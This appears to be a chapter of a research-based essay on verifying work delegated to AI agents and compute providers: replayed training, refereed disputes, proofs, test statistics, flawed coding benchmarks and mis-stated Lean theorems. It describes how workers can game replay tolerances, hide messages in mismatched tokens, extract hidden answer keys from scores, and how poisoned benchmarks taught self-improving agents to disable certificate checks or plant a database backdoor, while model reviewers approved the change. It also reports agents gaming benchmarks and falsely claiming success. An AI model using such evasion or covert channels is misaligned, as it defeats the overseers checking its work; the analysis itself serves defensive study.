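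Baker and colleagues consider agreements between states about how they develop AI. A state might, for example, promise not to train a model above a certain size. It would then declare its training runs, and inspectors would replay random parts of them. Both sides must trust the cluster that runs the replay, because the inspectors need correct results and the state needs its models kept secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar, earlier proposal by Shavit, in which AI chips would automatically save and fingerprint snapshots of the weights, and inspectors would check the logs of a sample of chips. Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient at this scale and suggested a neutral cluster instead.

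A neutral cluster may be hard to arrange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and lists it among the things that need early development.

Replaying the declared work also cannot reveal work that the state left out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore propose estimating the chips' total computation and checking that the declared runs account for nearly all of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that fingerprint all data entering and leaving a data centre. An inspector could later pick any fingerprint and demand the data behind it for a replay. The devices are meant to stop an operator from secretly moving the results of undeclared work out of the data centre.

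### How many segments to check

Suppose a share $f$ of the recorded segments would fail a replay, and the delegator picks $k$ segments at random. Each pick misses the bad segments with probability $1-f$, so the probability of finding at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

If the worker forged 1% of the segments, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding a forgery. If it forged 0.1%, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance. If it forged only one segment in 10,000, 300 checks have just a 3% chance, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000 checks.

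The formula does not include the length of the run, so sampling works best on long runs. If each segment has five steps, 300 checks repeat 1,500 steps. That is far more than Xia and colleagues' entire 100-step run, but only 1.5% of a 100,000-step run. In short runs, the formula slightly understates the chance of catching a bad step, because the delegator won't check the same segment twice. For a 200-step run with ten checks, Xia and colleagues give exact probabilities of 5%, 23% and 41% for one, five and ten bad steps.

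Replaying ten randomly chosen segments has about a 98% chance of catching a worker who skipped a third of the training to save money. But a saboteur may need to change only one segment. Every later segment starts from the altered weights and is computed correctly, so it passes its own replay. In a run of 10,000 segments, the delegator would have to check 9,500 for a 95% chance of including the altered one.

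Much the same is true of "glueing", Baker and colleagues' term for presenting pieces of different training runs as a single run. Each piece is genuine, so a re-run would fail only at the joins, and there may be so few of these that a random sample will probably miss them. Baker and colleagues recommend instead running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

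A checker can also sample the suspicious steps more heavily. Xia and colleagues rank the steps by how much the reported error and the weights changed, then take most of their sample from the top 15%. To test this ranking, they planted two kinds of fault in training runs. In 200-step runs of the seven-billion-weight model, the top 15% contained 9 of the 15 steps where they had quadrupled the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped an update.

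Xia and colleagues then used a smaller model to measure the effect on the number of checks and the length of the audit. To have at least a 90% chance of picking one of five steps with a wrong learning rate, the delegator needed 12 checks instead of the 37 needed with plain random sampling, and the audit took about half as long. With five skipped updates, the delegator needed 46 checks, and the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling. These results are somewhat artificial, since the researchers chose the number of checks knowing where the faults were. The rankings also rely on figures that the worker reports. A worker who knows the rule can report smooth figures, and the delegator will find out only by replaying those steps.

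### Why honest replays can disagree

Unlike in the cases so far, a mismatch between trained models often doesn't mean that something is wrong, because two honest parties can follow the same instructions and get slightly different weights.

Re-running the same computation can give a slightly different result because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and when it adds another 0.4 it gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units that work in parallel, and the split can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests it processes together.

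The simplest remedy is to accept small differences. The Proof-of-Learning rule, which *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) restates as a formula, does this. Let $\theta_i$ be a recorded checkpoint, $x_i$ the data that followed it and $g$ the training procedure. The delegator computes $g(\theta_i, x_i)$ and accepts the next recorded checkpoint $\theta_{i+1}$ if

$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\, g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

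where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

A dishonest worker can use the tolerance too. The distance $d$ summarises millions of weights in a single number, and as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes, several different checkpoints can fall below the threshold. Each replay also starts from the worker's own recorded checkpoint, so it misses any shift the worker introduced earlier. Honest rounding errors partly cancel out because they point in no particular direction, but a worker can push every segment the same way, staying within $\varepsilon$ each time, and end up far from the model that honest training would have given.

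Proof-of-Learning proved vulnerable to deliberate attack. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) cites *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) for many practical attacks, and describes such methods as perhaps suitable only for low-value tasks. *OVIG* (2026) attributes part of the weakness to distance margins that are too wide, especially when the replayed segments are long. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists proof of learning as an unsolved problem.

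Later work has tried either to remove the differences between honest runs or to describe them more precisely. Xia and colleagues remove them by forcing the chip to do its sums in a fixed order. Their replays matched the original run bit for bit over 2,100 steps, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The method requires the same type of chip and the same software on both sides. It made each training step 13% to 50% longer for the seven-billion-weight model, depending on the length of the training texts, and up to 79% longer for a smaller model. The fixed order causes nearly all of the delay; the fingerprints and checkpoints add less than 1%. Every step is slower for the worker, whether or not the delegator ever checks it.

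*OVIG* takes the second approach. It allows for different hardware and checks the gradients, the adjustments that training computes for each weight, against the drift that honest machines produce. The gradients contain much more detail than a single distance at the end of a segment.

Replaying a language model's answers is easier than replaying its training, because the delegator can check an answer without generating it again. The model produces text one token at a time, usually with some randomness, and a recorded seed fixes the random choices. If the delegator regenerated the answer with the same seed, a rounding difference could still change a token where the choice was close, and everything after it might then differ. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem. The delegator feeds the question and the complete claimed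 answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the model's prediction at every position, then applies the recorded seed and counts the tokens that don't match. Each prediction is based on the claimed text before it, so one mismatch doesn't cause others. A single pass is also much faster than generating the answer again.

Some providers may save money by storing a model's weights with only four bits each, which can make its answers worse. In *DiFR* (2025), a test of this kind distinguished such a model from the full version almost perfectly after 300 tokens of output. Anyone with a trusted copy of an open model can use the same idea to spot-check a provider today by always requesting the most likely token, which makes a seed unnecessary.

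Tolerating mismatches also lets a worker send a message through its choice of mismatched tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each mismatched token can carry up to $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. If the delegator tolerated one mismatch in a hundred, a million tokens of apparently normal output could carry about 21 kilobytes. That is tiny compared with a large model's weights, but more than enough for passwords or encryption keys.

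A useful replay of an AI agent's whole task may be impossible. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines failures on one commercial platform where agents write and repair software. When the platform restarts an agent from a saved state, the agent decides afresh what to do, so replay "recovers position but not behaviour". A second attempt at the compressor would probably produce a different compressor, and the difference would not be evidence against the first. The delegator can still replay the mechanical parts, such as compiling the agent's source code or running its training program to train the model, but the replay takes the source code and training program as inputs and does not test them.

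### Two workers and a referee

A delegator that lacks the resources to re-run a task can hire a second worker to do the same task. If the two results agree, the delegator accepts them. If they disagree, it has to find out who is wrong without repeating the whole task itself.

In papers published from 2011 onwards, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed a way to settle such disputes with less computation, called refereed delegation. Both workers began from the same state and finished in different ones, so they must have diverged at some first step. The referee, who may be the delegator, finds that step and runs only that step.

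Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, give a small example with a four-step computation. Each party records the values $z_1, z_2, z_3, z_4$ after the four steps, makes one fingerprint for the first pair and one for the second, and combines these into an overall fingerprint. Suppose the overall fingerprints differ but those for the first pair match, so the parties agree on $z_1$ and $z_2$. The referee then opens the second pair and finds that they disagree on $z_3$. The referee runs the third step on the agreed value $z_2$, and whoever reported a $z_3$ that differs from the result is wrong. Each comparison halves the number of steps left to search, so a dispute over a million steps takes about 20 comparisons.

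Arun and colleagues adapted the method to neural network training in a system called Verde. A single training step of a large model is still a lot of work for a referee, so Verde first finds the disputed step and then the disputed operation within it, such as one matrix multiplication.

Verde finds the step in a few rounds with many checkpoints each, instead of by repeated halving. For example, each worker might save 20 checkpoints during a run of 8,000 steps. The referee compares the checkpoints' fingerprints and finds the first stretch of 400 steps where the workers diverge. Both workers repeat that stretch with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and then repeat those to find the single step. Each worker repeats about 5% of the training. With 100 checkpoints per round, it would be about 1%, but the stored checkpoints of a model with eight billion weights would take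 up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

For the disputed step, each worker sends fingerprints of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where the fingerprints differ. Sometimes the referee can settle the dispute without computing anything, for example if one worker used an operation that isn't in the agreed model. Otherwise it runs only the disputed operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

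Two honest workers must get identical results for this to work, or the referee would treat a rounding difference as fraud. Verde therefore comes with RepOps, a library that does additions in the same order on different graphics processors. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer training and inference (running a finished model) take with it than with ordinary software:

| Model and hardware | Inference | Training |
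|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two workers who each take 67% longer use about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary training run. On the older T4 chip, the factor is about 9.5. The real factor is probably higher, because both sides of the comparison used 32-bit numbers, while people usually train large models with shorter, faster ones. RepOps, as Arun and colleagues describe it, works only on one graphics processor at a time, while large training runs use thousands.

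The referee is guaranteed to accept the honest result if at least one worker is honest. If both workers deliver the same wrong result, no dispute arises. If they deliver different wrong results, the referee shows that one is wrong and accepts the other. Arun and colleagues therefore say that a practical system would need workers who are unlikely to collude or fail together.

In some blockchain systems, only one worker does the task and anyone else may challenge the result. This avoids a second run, but the delegator has to wait for possible challenges, often for several days.

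### Proofs and attested hardware

With a cryptographic proof, the delegator needs only one worker and repeats nothing, but the worker has to do extra computing to make the proof. According to Arun and colleagues, making a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the program. For a small model with 125 million weights, a proof took over a minute for one pass and about 15 minutes for one training step. Those measurements come from 2024 papers, and newer systems may have improved on them. Xia and colleagues mention more recent systems that prove the kind of fine-tuning they audit, but note that the worker still has to do the computing needed to make the proofs. In 2026, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues described this extra computing as a main obstacle.

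Attestation relies on a special chip instead of mathematics. The chip identifies the program it has loaded, keeps the operator from interfering with it, and signs a statement about what it ran. This avoids the extra computation of a second worker or a proof. But the delegator has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. *OVIG* cites recent research on AI workloads in such hardware, which found remaining risks from the chip's internal design and from the machine around it. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

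A proof, an attestation and a successful replay require different resources, but they all certify that a particular program, run on particular inputs, gives a particular output. A proof or an attestation can also show that someone ran the program, which a replay cannot do without the constraints on uniqueness. None of them shows whether running that program on those inputs was a good idea.

### When the inputs are malicious

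Suppose the agent wrote a line into the compressor's source code that corrupts every file that has a certain mark. When the delegator compiles the source in the trusted domain, the result is exactly the program that the agent delivered, so the replay succeeds even though the program corrupts those files.

Software developers have long used this kind of replay, which they call reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets an identical program. This takes work, because compilers and packaging tools may insert the date, the folder name or a list of files in whatever order the disk returns them. Once a build is reproducible, several people can compile the program independently and compare fingerprints. If someone tampered with the official download after compilation, its fingerprint will differ from theirs.

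This is valuable because source code is much easier to read than a compiled program. But someone still has to read the source and the build scripts, since a faithful rebuild from the xz Utils packages released in early 2024 would have reproduced their backdoor ("What harm can a fully correct result do?").

Inspecting the inputs is harder for trained models. The delegator may have all the training data and still not notice a few hundred examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the worker committed to before training. A replay would accept such a run because the worker declared the data, trained on it as agreed and recorded every step correctly. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious data could plant backdoors that undermine later safety tests, and they treat inspecting the data as a separate task.

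Even reading every declared input may not be enough. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson described a compiler that recognises the source code of the Unix login program and adds a secret password to the compiled version. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second change that makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes when compiling it. After compiling this source once, he could remove both changes from it, and the compiler would still insert them into each new version of itself.

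Two people who compile the clean login program with this compromised compiler get identical results, and both copies accept the secret password. A reproducible build can't reveal the problem if everyone uses the same compromised tool. Diverse double-compiling, which includes compiling the compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, can help ("Which further checks catch malice, and what do they cost?").

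A model that someone else has trained can cause the same problem. Fine-tuning usually starts from one, and in Xia and colleagues' procedure both sides fix its fingerprint before the work begins. If that model contains a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, an honest worker will still produce a backdoored model, and every replay will match.

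## How much does a passing score establish?

A replay can succeed even if the program corrupts files, so the delegator also has to check how the program behaves. Suppose the compressor restores all 1,000 hidden files byte for byte on a machine where it could not forge the result. The delegator now wants to know how often it will fail on the files the company actually backs up.

### What a thousand passes prove

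Let $p$ be the share of the company's files that the compressor would ruin. As with the replayed segments, the chance that $n$ random picks miss every failure is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 files is about 0.004%, so the delegator can practically rule that rate out. With a failure rate of 0.1% the chance is 37%, so a perfect score is no surprise. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

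$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 files, it lets the delegator say with 95% confidence that the compressor ruins less than 0.3% of files, meaning that a worse compressor would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. The probability that this compressor is that good also depends on how good compressors from such workers usually are, so it may not be 95%.

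A bound of 0.3% is weak for a backup tool, because a company with two million files could lose almost 6,000 of them without contradicting the test result. Lowering the bound to one file in a million would take three million test files with no failures. This is feasible for a compressor, because the right answer for each file is the file itself, but not for a task where an expert has to write every expected answer by hand.

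The bound also holds only if the test files are a random sample of the files in use. If the delegator takes all 1,000 from one department's shared folder, most of them may be spreadsheets built from a few templates. The test would then amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent trials, and it would not show how the compressor handles the video archive. A compressor tested only on files under one gigabyte may fail on a file over four gigabytes.

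Finally, the worker must have finished the program before the delegator drew the files. Otherwise the worker could have tuned it to those files, and the calculation would be invalid.

Even when all of this holds, $p$ depends on the mix of files that normally arrives. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one ordinary file in a billion hardly changes $p$, but an attacker can send the trigger at any time (discussed in "Can testing find a fault that was hidden on purpose?").

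### What repeated submissions give away

Workers who fail usually get to try again. A compressor that ruins 0.3% of files has a 5% chance of passing. If a worker submits 20 compressors that are all this bad but fail on different files, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. This can happen without any cheating if the worker keeps changing the compressor until a version passes.

If the delegator reports only "rejected" after each failed attempt, it can correct for repeated attempts by dividing the 5% equally among them. With $m$ attempts, the bound becomes $\ln(20m)/n$. For 20 attempts and 1,000 files, this is 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

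Scores reveal much more than rejections do. Suppose the task is to label 1,000 bank transactions as fraudulent or honest, and the delegator reports how many labels are right. The worker labels everything honest, then changes the first label and submits again. The score goes up by one if that transaction was fraudulent and down by one if it wasn't. By repeating this for each transaction, the worker can get the complete answer key in about a thousand submissions without knowing anything about fraud. A submitted program can also reveal information about hidden files that the worker never sees. If it deliberately fails whenever a file has some property, the score shows how many of the files have it.

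In the worst case, the worker uses each reported score to choose its next program. There are 1,000 possible failing scores, so after 19 reports the worker may be on any of $1{,}000^{19}$ paths. A bound that holds for all of them is about 13%. Most workers would produce something far better, but the delegator can't tell from the passing score whether its worker did.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the construction of EdgeBench, another agent benchmark. Its developers reported that agents reconstructed hidden targets from the feedback they received and overfitted to random seeds that the judge reused.

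For the compressor, the delegator can draw 1,000 fresh files for every submission, so learning about the old files doesn't help the worker. The delegator still has to correct for the chance that one of many submissions passes by luck. When test items are hard to produce, delegators often compromise by giving detailed feedback on a practice set and using the hidden set only once, at the end.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

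For some results, a few random tests establish far more than a thousand compressed files do. Suppose the worker multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, and returns the product $C$. The ordinary method takes $1{,}000^3 = 10^9$ multiplications. If the worker falsified one of the million entries in $C$, a delegator who recomputed only a few entries would almost certainly miss it.

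In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a better check. The delegator picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

The delegator first multiplies $B$ by the column, then multiplies $A$ by the resulting column, so it never multiplies two full tables together. One round takes about three million multiplications.

Here is the check on a small case, where the worker has returned 51 in the bottom right corner instead of 50:

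$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $r=(1,1)$, the left side is $(41, 93)$ and the right side is $(41, 94)$, so the delegator catches the error. The column $(0,1)$ also catches it. The other two possible columns, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, miss it because they multiply the wrong entry by zero.

The check catches a wrong $C$ at least half the time, whatever the worker did to $C$. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has some nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. Fix every entry of $r$ except $r_j$, and let $s$ be their contribution to entry $i$ of $Dr$. That entry equals $s$ if $r_j = 0$ and $s + d_{ij}$ if $r_j = 1$. These values differ, so at most one is zero, and a coin flip for $r_j$ exposes the error with probability at least one half.

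This argument holds for both hardware faults and deliberate cheating, even by an adversary who knows Freivalds' method, as long as the delegator picks $r$ after receiving $C$. Twenty rounds take about $6\times10^7$ multiplications, roughly a seventeenth of the full computation, and miss a wrong answer with probability at most $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million.

A random column mixes all the entries of the table, so a single wrong entry changes the result of at least half of all possible tests. With the compressor, a failure on a file the delegator didn't try has no effect on the results for the files it did try.

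The case is also strong because the relation $C = AB$ covers everything the delegator wants from $C$, and because only one table satisfies it. The worker therefore can't choose among correct answers, as the malicious compressor could when it spelled out a message. The check is somewhat weaker when real computations round their numbers, since the delegator then has to accept small differences. It also covers only one product at a time. If the worker delivers a multiplication program instead of a table, the delegator has to repeat the check each time the program is used.

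### Tests that reject right work and tests that accept wrong work

For most tasks, nobody can write down the relation as completely as $C = AB$, so the delegator writes tests meant to approximate it. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show that such tests can be poor approximations even after experts have reviewed them.

Experts built SWE-bench Verified by reviewing 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each audited problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

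In the largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details the task never mentioned. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests also covered work the task didn't describe. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

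Both kinds of test reject correct work. The audit doesn't show how often tests accept incorrect work, because OpenAI started from problems that a model had failed, and tests that accept bad patches would mostly belong to problems that models pass. For the same reason, the 59.4% rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 362 problems. The flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark.

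When a test demands something that the task doesn't mention, a pass can suggest that the worker had prior exposure to the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which a solver could not reasonably have guessed. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some problems.

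OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because it found that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

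This second audit did look for tests that accept wrong work, a problem it called low coverage. The agents found it in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69), the largest disagreement between the two groups. Both figures are probably too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an incomplete fix that passes leaves no such record. Weak tests also enabled most of the successful attacks on SplitBench.

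Rejecting right results and accepting wrong ones affect the meaning of a pass very differently. Let $a$ be the chance that the tests accept a right result and $b$ the chance that they accept a wrong one. A pass multiplies the odds that the result is right by $a/b$. Suppose half of the results are right, and the tests accept 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The odds after a pass are nine to one. If stricter tests rejected half of the right results that now pass and still accepted 10% of the wrong ones, the odds would be 4.5 to one, and the delegator would mainly have lost good work. If the original tests accepted 30% of wrong results instead of 10%, the odds would fall to three to one.

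The value of $b$ also depends on the worker. Careless mistakes are more or less random, and decent tests catch most of them. A worker who knows what the tests overlook can make $b$ close to 1, and then a pass is little evidence that the result is correct.

The delegator can estimate $b$ for ordinary mistakes by introducing some on purpose. Whenever Shaikh and colleagues add a check to their software platform after a failure, they reintroduce the fault and see whether the check detects it. They deleted two checks that no planted fault could trigger. The delegator could make the compressor drop the last block of a file, lose empty files, or change a single byte, and see whether the grader rejects the result each time.

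### Would the worker pass again?

A delegator may also want to use the score to judge the worker, for instance to decide whether to give it tasks that nobody can check. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* tests how well recorded scores support such judgments. Besides the re-grading and repeated runs described earlier, it checks whether the answer came from some traceable computation and whether the agent's claim of success was true. A score counts as stable if it stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

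The study gave five agents 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Grading the same output five times always produced the same verdict. But when the agents did the work again, between 18% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 46% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 50 tasks that all five repeated changed band.

These rates also vary between rounds. In a separate round of 87 tasks, which included the same 50, only 25% of Sonnet's tasks changed band. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks would change band, but the study found 23 that did. In the larger round, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them all five times.

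An agent that succeeds two times out of five has still produced a compressor that works, and a delegator who has frozen that compressor can keep using it. The failures become a problem when the delegator takes one success as a sign of how the agent will do on later attempts.

Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes among the repeated tasks (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) did. The study took these from public leaderboard runs by five agents on 66 tasks. Results ranged from 2 of 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 27 of 47 for Claude Opus 5.5, but the submitters used their own set-ups, so these figures don't reliably rank the agents.

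The other 58% are not necessarily wrong answers. Most of the rejected Terminal-Bench passes failed because they were unstable, with 68 of the 180 changing band over the five runs. Only 24 failed the re-grading check, and those include passes on tasks that can't be graded offline.

The check for traceable computation is harder to interpret. On Agents' Last Exam, 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 assessed passes failed this check, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5. Usually the right value was in the output but not in anything the agent had computed or read. In a few cases the agent copied a value from the task description when it was supposed to work it out.

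Shao and colleagues describe a task that asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best solution, with 60 comparisons, is public knowledge, and the agent got full marks by writing it down without any search. Whether this is a fault depends on what the delegator wanted. The result should satisfy a delegator who needs a sorting network, but it doesn't show whether the agent can discover new ones.

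Shao and colleagues measured differences of 0.45 to 1.00 where they had scores with and without such a shortcut, so in the worst cases the shortcut accounted for the whole score. They used a language model to identify the shortcuts, with checks against the records of each run.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A theorem with a machine-checked proof is the strictest specification available for a program, because it covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. To re-check a proof in Lean, the delegator installs its own copies of Lean and the mathematical library. It also supplies its own copy of the theorem's statement, so that the worker can't weaken it, and has the kernel check every step of the proof. Then it lists the axioms the proof relies on. The list will show whether the worker left a placeholder in place of a missing step or assumed the difficult part as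 a new axiom. This procedure would also reject the earlier invalid proof, whose author had switched off the kernel check.

If the proof passes the kernel's check, the statement follows from the accepted axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. The delegator doesn't need to test sample inputs or assume that the worker is honest. The check doesn't establish that the statement is the one the delegator meant.

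Someone might state the theorem for the compressor this way: for every file $x$, if decompressing the compressed version of $x$ returns a file $y$, then $y = x$. A decompressor that always stops with an error message satisfies this theorem because it never returns a file, yet it would be useless for restoring a backup. The theorem should also require that decompression succeeds. A reader could check thousands of lines of proof without noticing the omission, since every line would be correct.

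Something similar happened in November 2025 with number 124 in a public collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. It concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers and had been open for almost thirty years. Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic. Within hours it produced a proof that Lean accepted. Mathematicians then went back to Erdős's papers. As Terence Tao explained at the time, Erdős had posed the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result. The proof was sound, but it settled the easier version, and the harder one was still open.

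The omission originated with Erdős, so comparing the Lean statement with one of those two papers might not have revealed it. Finding it required knowing what the question was supposed to be. Even a well-stated theorem can permit harmful behaviour that its author never thought to exclude, as with one verified checker (see "What harm can a fully correct result do?").

### Who wrote the specification?

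Sometimes the worker writes its own tests, as on the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, where the same agent writes a component and its test suite. A pass then shows that the code agrees with the tests, but if the agent misunderstood the request, both may be wrong in the same way. Some of these faults appeared only when the platform started the whole application. In one case, every earlier check had passed, but the finished website had no styling because nothing compiled its style sheets.

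Checks written by the platform's own team had the opposite problem, blocking correct work in twelve incidents. One check called a service without the login information it required, and the service correctly rejected the request. The check reported this as a fault six times over about an hour, and no repair to the service could have made the check pass. In the worst incident, an agent worked on a task for 107 turns without getting any change accepted.

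All of these people and agents were presumably trying to write good tests. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) examines what happens when the person writing the tests is malicious. The targets were three research systems in which a coding agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, studies its failures, and rewrites its own tools or instructions to score better. The attacker only supplies the benchmark and can't tamper directly with the agent or the language model inside it. The title refers to Thompson's compiler because a corrupted agent may produce corrupted versions of itself.

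In the most successful attack, the tasks asked for code that fetches a web page over a secure connection. Such code normally checks the site's certificate to guard against impostors. The test servers all used certificates that fail this check, so the only way to pass was to switch the check off. Within a few rounds, two of the systems (SICA and Hyperagents) had given themselves standing instructions to do so.

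Roesner and Kohno then gave the improved agents ten ordinary tasks with normal certificates, three times each. In every poisoned run of these two systems, all 30 solutions left the certificate check off. When agents had trained on the same tasks with normal certificates, all 30 of their solutions were safe. The unsafe code still fetches pages from legitimate sites, so a delegator who tested only whether it works would accept it.

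The third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, resisted the attack better. It is instructed to make general improvements and avoid ones that fit a particular benchmark, and in early experiments it never built the kind of tool the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno rewrote these instructions, which a real attacker could not have done. With the model Qwen3.5-397B, the modified system wrote unsafe code in all 30 solutions, in both runs, but it wrote none with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b.

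They also tried to teach the agents a real backdoor. The tasks asked for code that looks up a single record. In one version, the example solutions also returned the entire database when a request contained a certain keyword, but the tests ignored this. In the other version, the hidden tests required it. This attack mostly failed:

| System and model | Backdoor in the tests | Runs | Ordinary solutions with the backdoor |
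|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b | Shown, not required | 2 | 0 of 30 in both |
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | Shown, not required | 2 | 0 of 30 in both |
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b | Required | 1 | Agent never adopted it |
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | Required | 2 | 12 of 30, then 0 of 30 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Required | 1 | Agent never adopted it |
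| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Required | 1 | Agent never adopted it |

In the one successful run, 12 of the agent's 30 solutions to harmless tasks contained a hidden way to extract every record, including one marked secret. Most of the other 18 were too broken to run, so they aren't evidence of restraint. The result is alarming, but it came from one of two runs on a system whose instructions the researchers had changed, and no unmodified system learned the backdoor.

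Roesner and Kohno suggest a reason for the difference between the two attacks. Switching off certificate checks is common in public code, and there are legitimate reasons to do it on an internal network, so the models had already learned the practice and readily turned it into a rule. The models tended to treat the backdoor as specific to the program they were working on.

Once an agent had learned the unsafe behavior, it was hard to remove. The researchers took one poisoned agent from each of the three systems and let it continue on harmless tests, but at least 28 of 30 solutions were still unsafe. When they used a general security benchmark with an added certificate task, at least 27 were still unsafe. Only tests written specifically against this flaw substantially reduced the number, to 8 for the modified Darwin Gödel Machine and 0 for the other two systems.

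Review by other language models didn't reliably help. In SICA, a committee of three model reviewers must consider every change. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three supported making an unsafe rule "universal and unconditional" because it raised the score. When Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer whose only job was security, it approved the change in the first round and rejected it in the second.

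A delegator who uses someone else's tests can check for this kind of poisoning by writing a careful solution and running the tests on it before any worker sees them. In the certificate benchmark, the careful solution fails. The same check would have exposed many of the flawed SWE-bench tasks, where a correct patch fails because its function name doesn't match the one in the tests. The delegator should find out what the tests require before accepting work because it passes them.

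## Can testing find a fault that was hidden on purpose?

Even careful tests and a complete specification can miss the backdoored compressor from the first section, which corrupts marked files and handles all others perfectly. Suppose that every file the company archives has a 64-bit identifier in its header, and the compressor ruins a file only if the identifier has one particular value. There are $2^{64}$ possible values, about 18 billion billion. If the test files have random identifiers, the chance that any of 1,000 files sets off the fault is about

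$$\frac{1{,}000}{2^{64}} \approx 5\times10^{-17}.$$

The delegator would need to test about $1.3\times10^{19}$ files to have a 50% chance of hitting the value. At a million files a second, that would take roughly 400,000 years.

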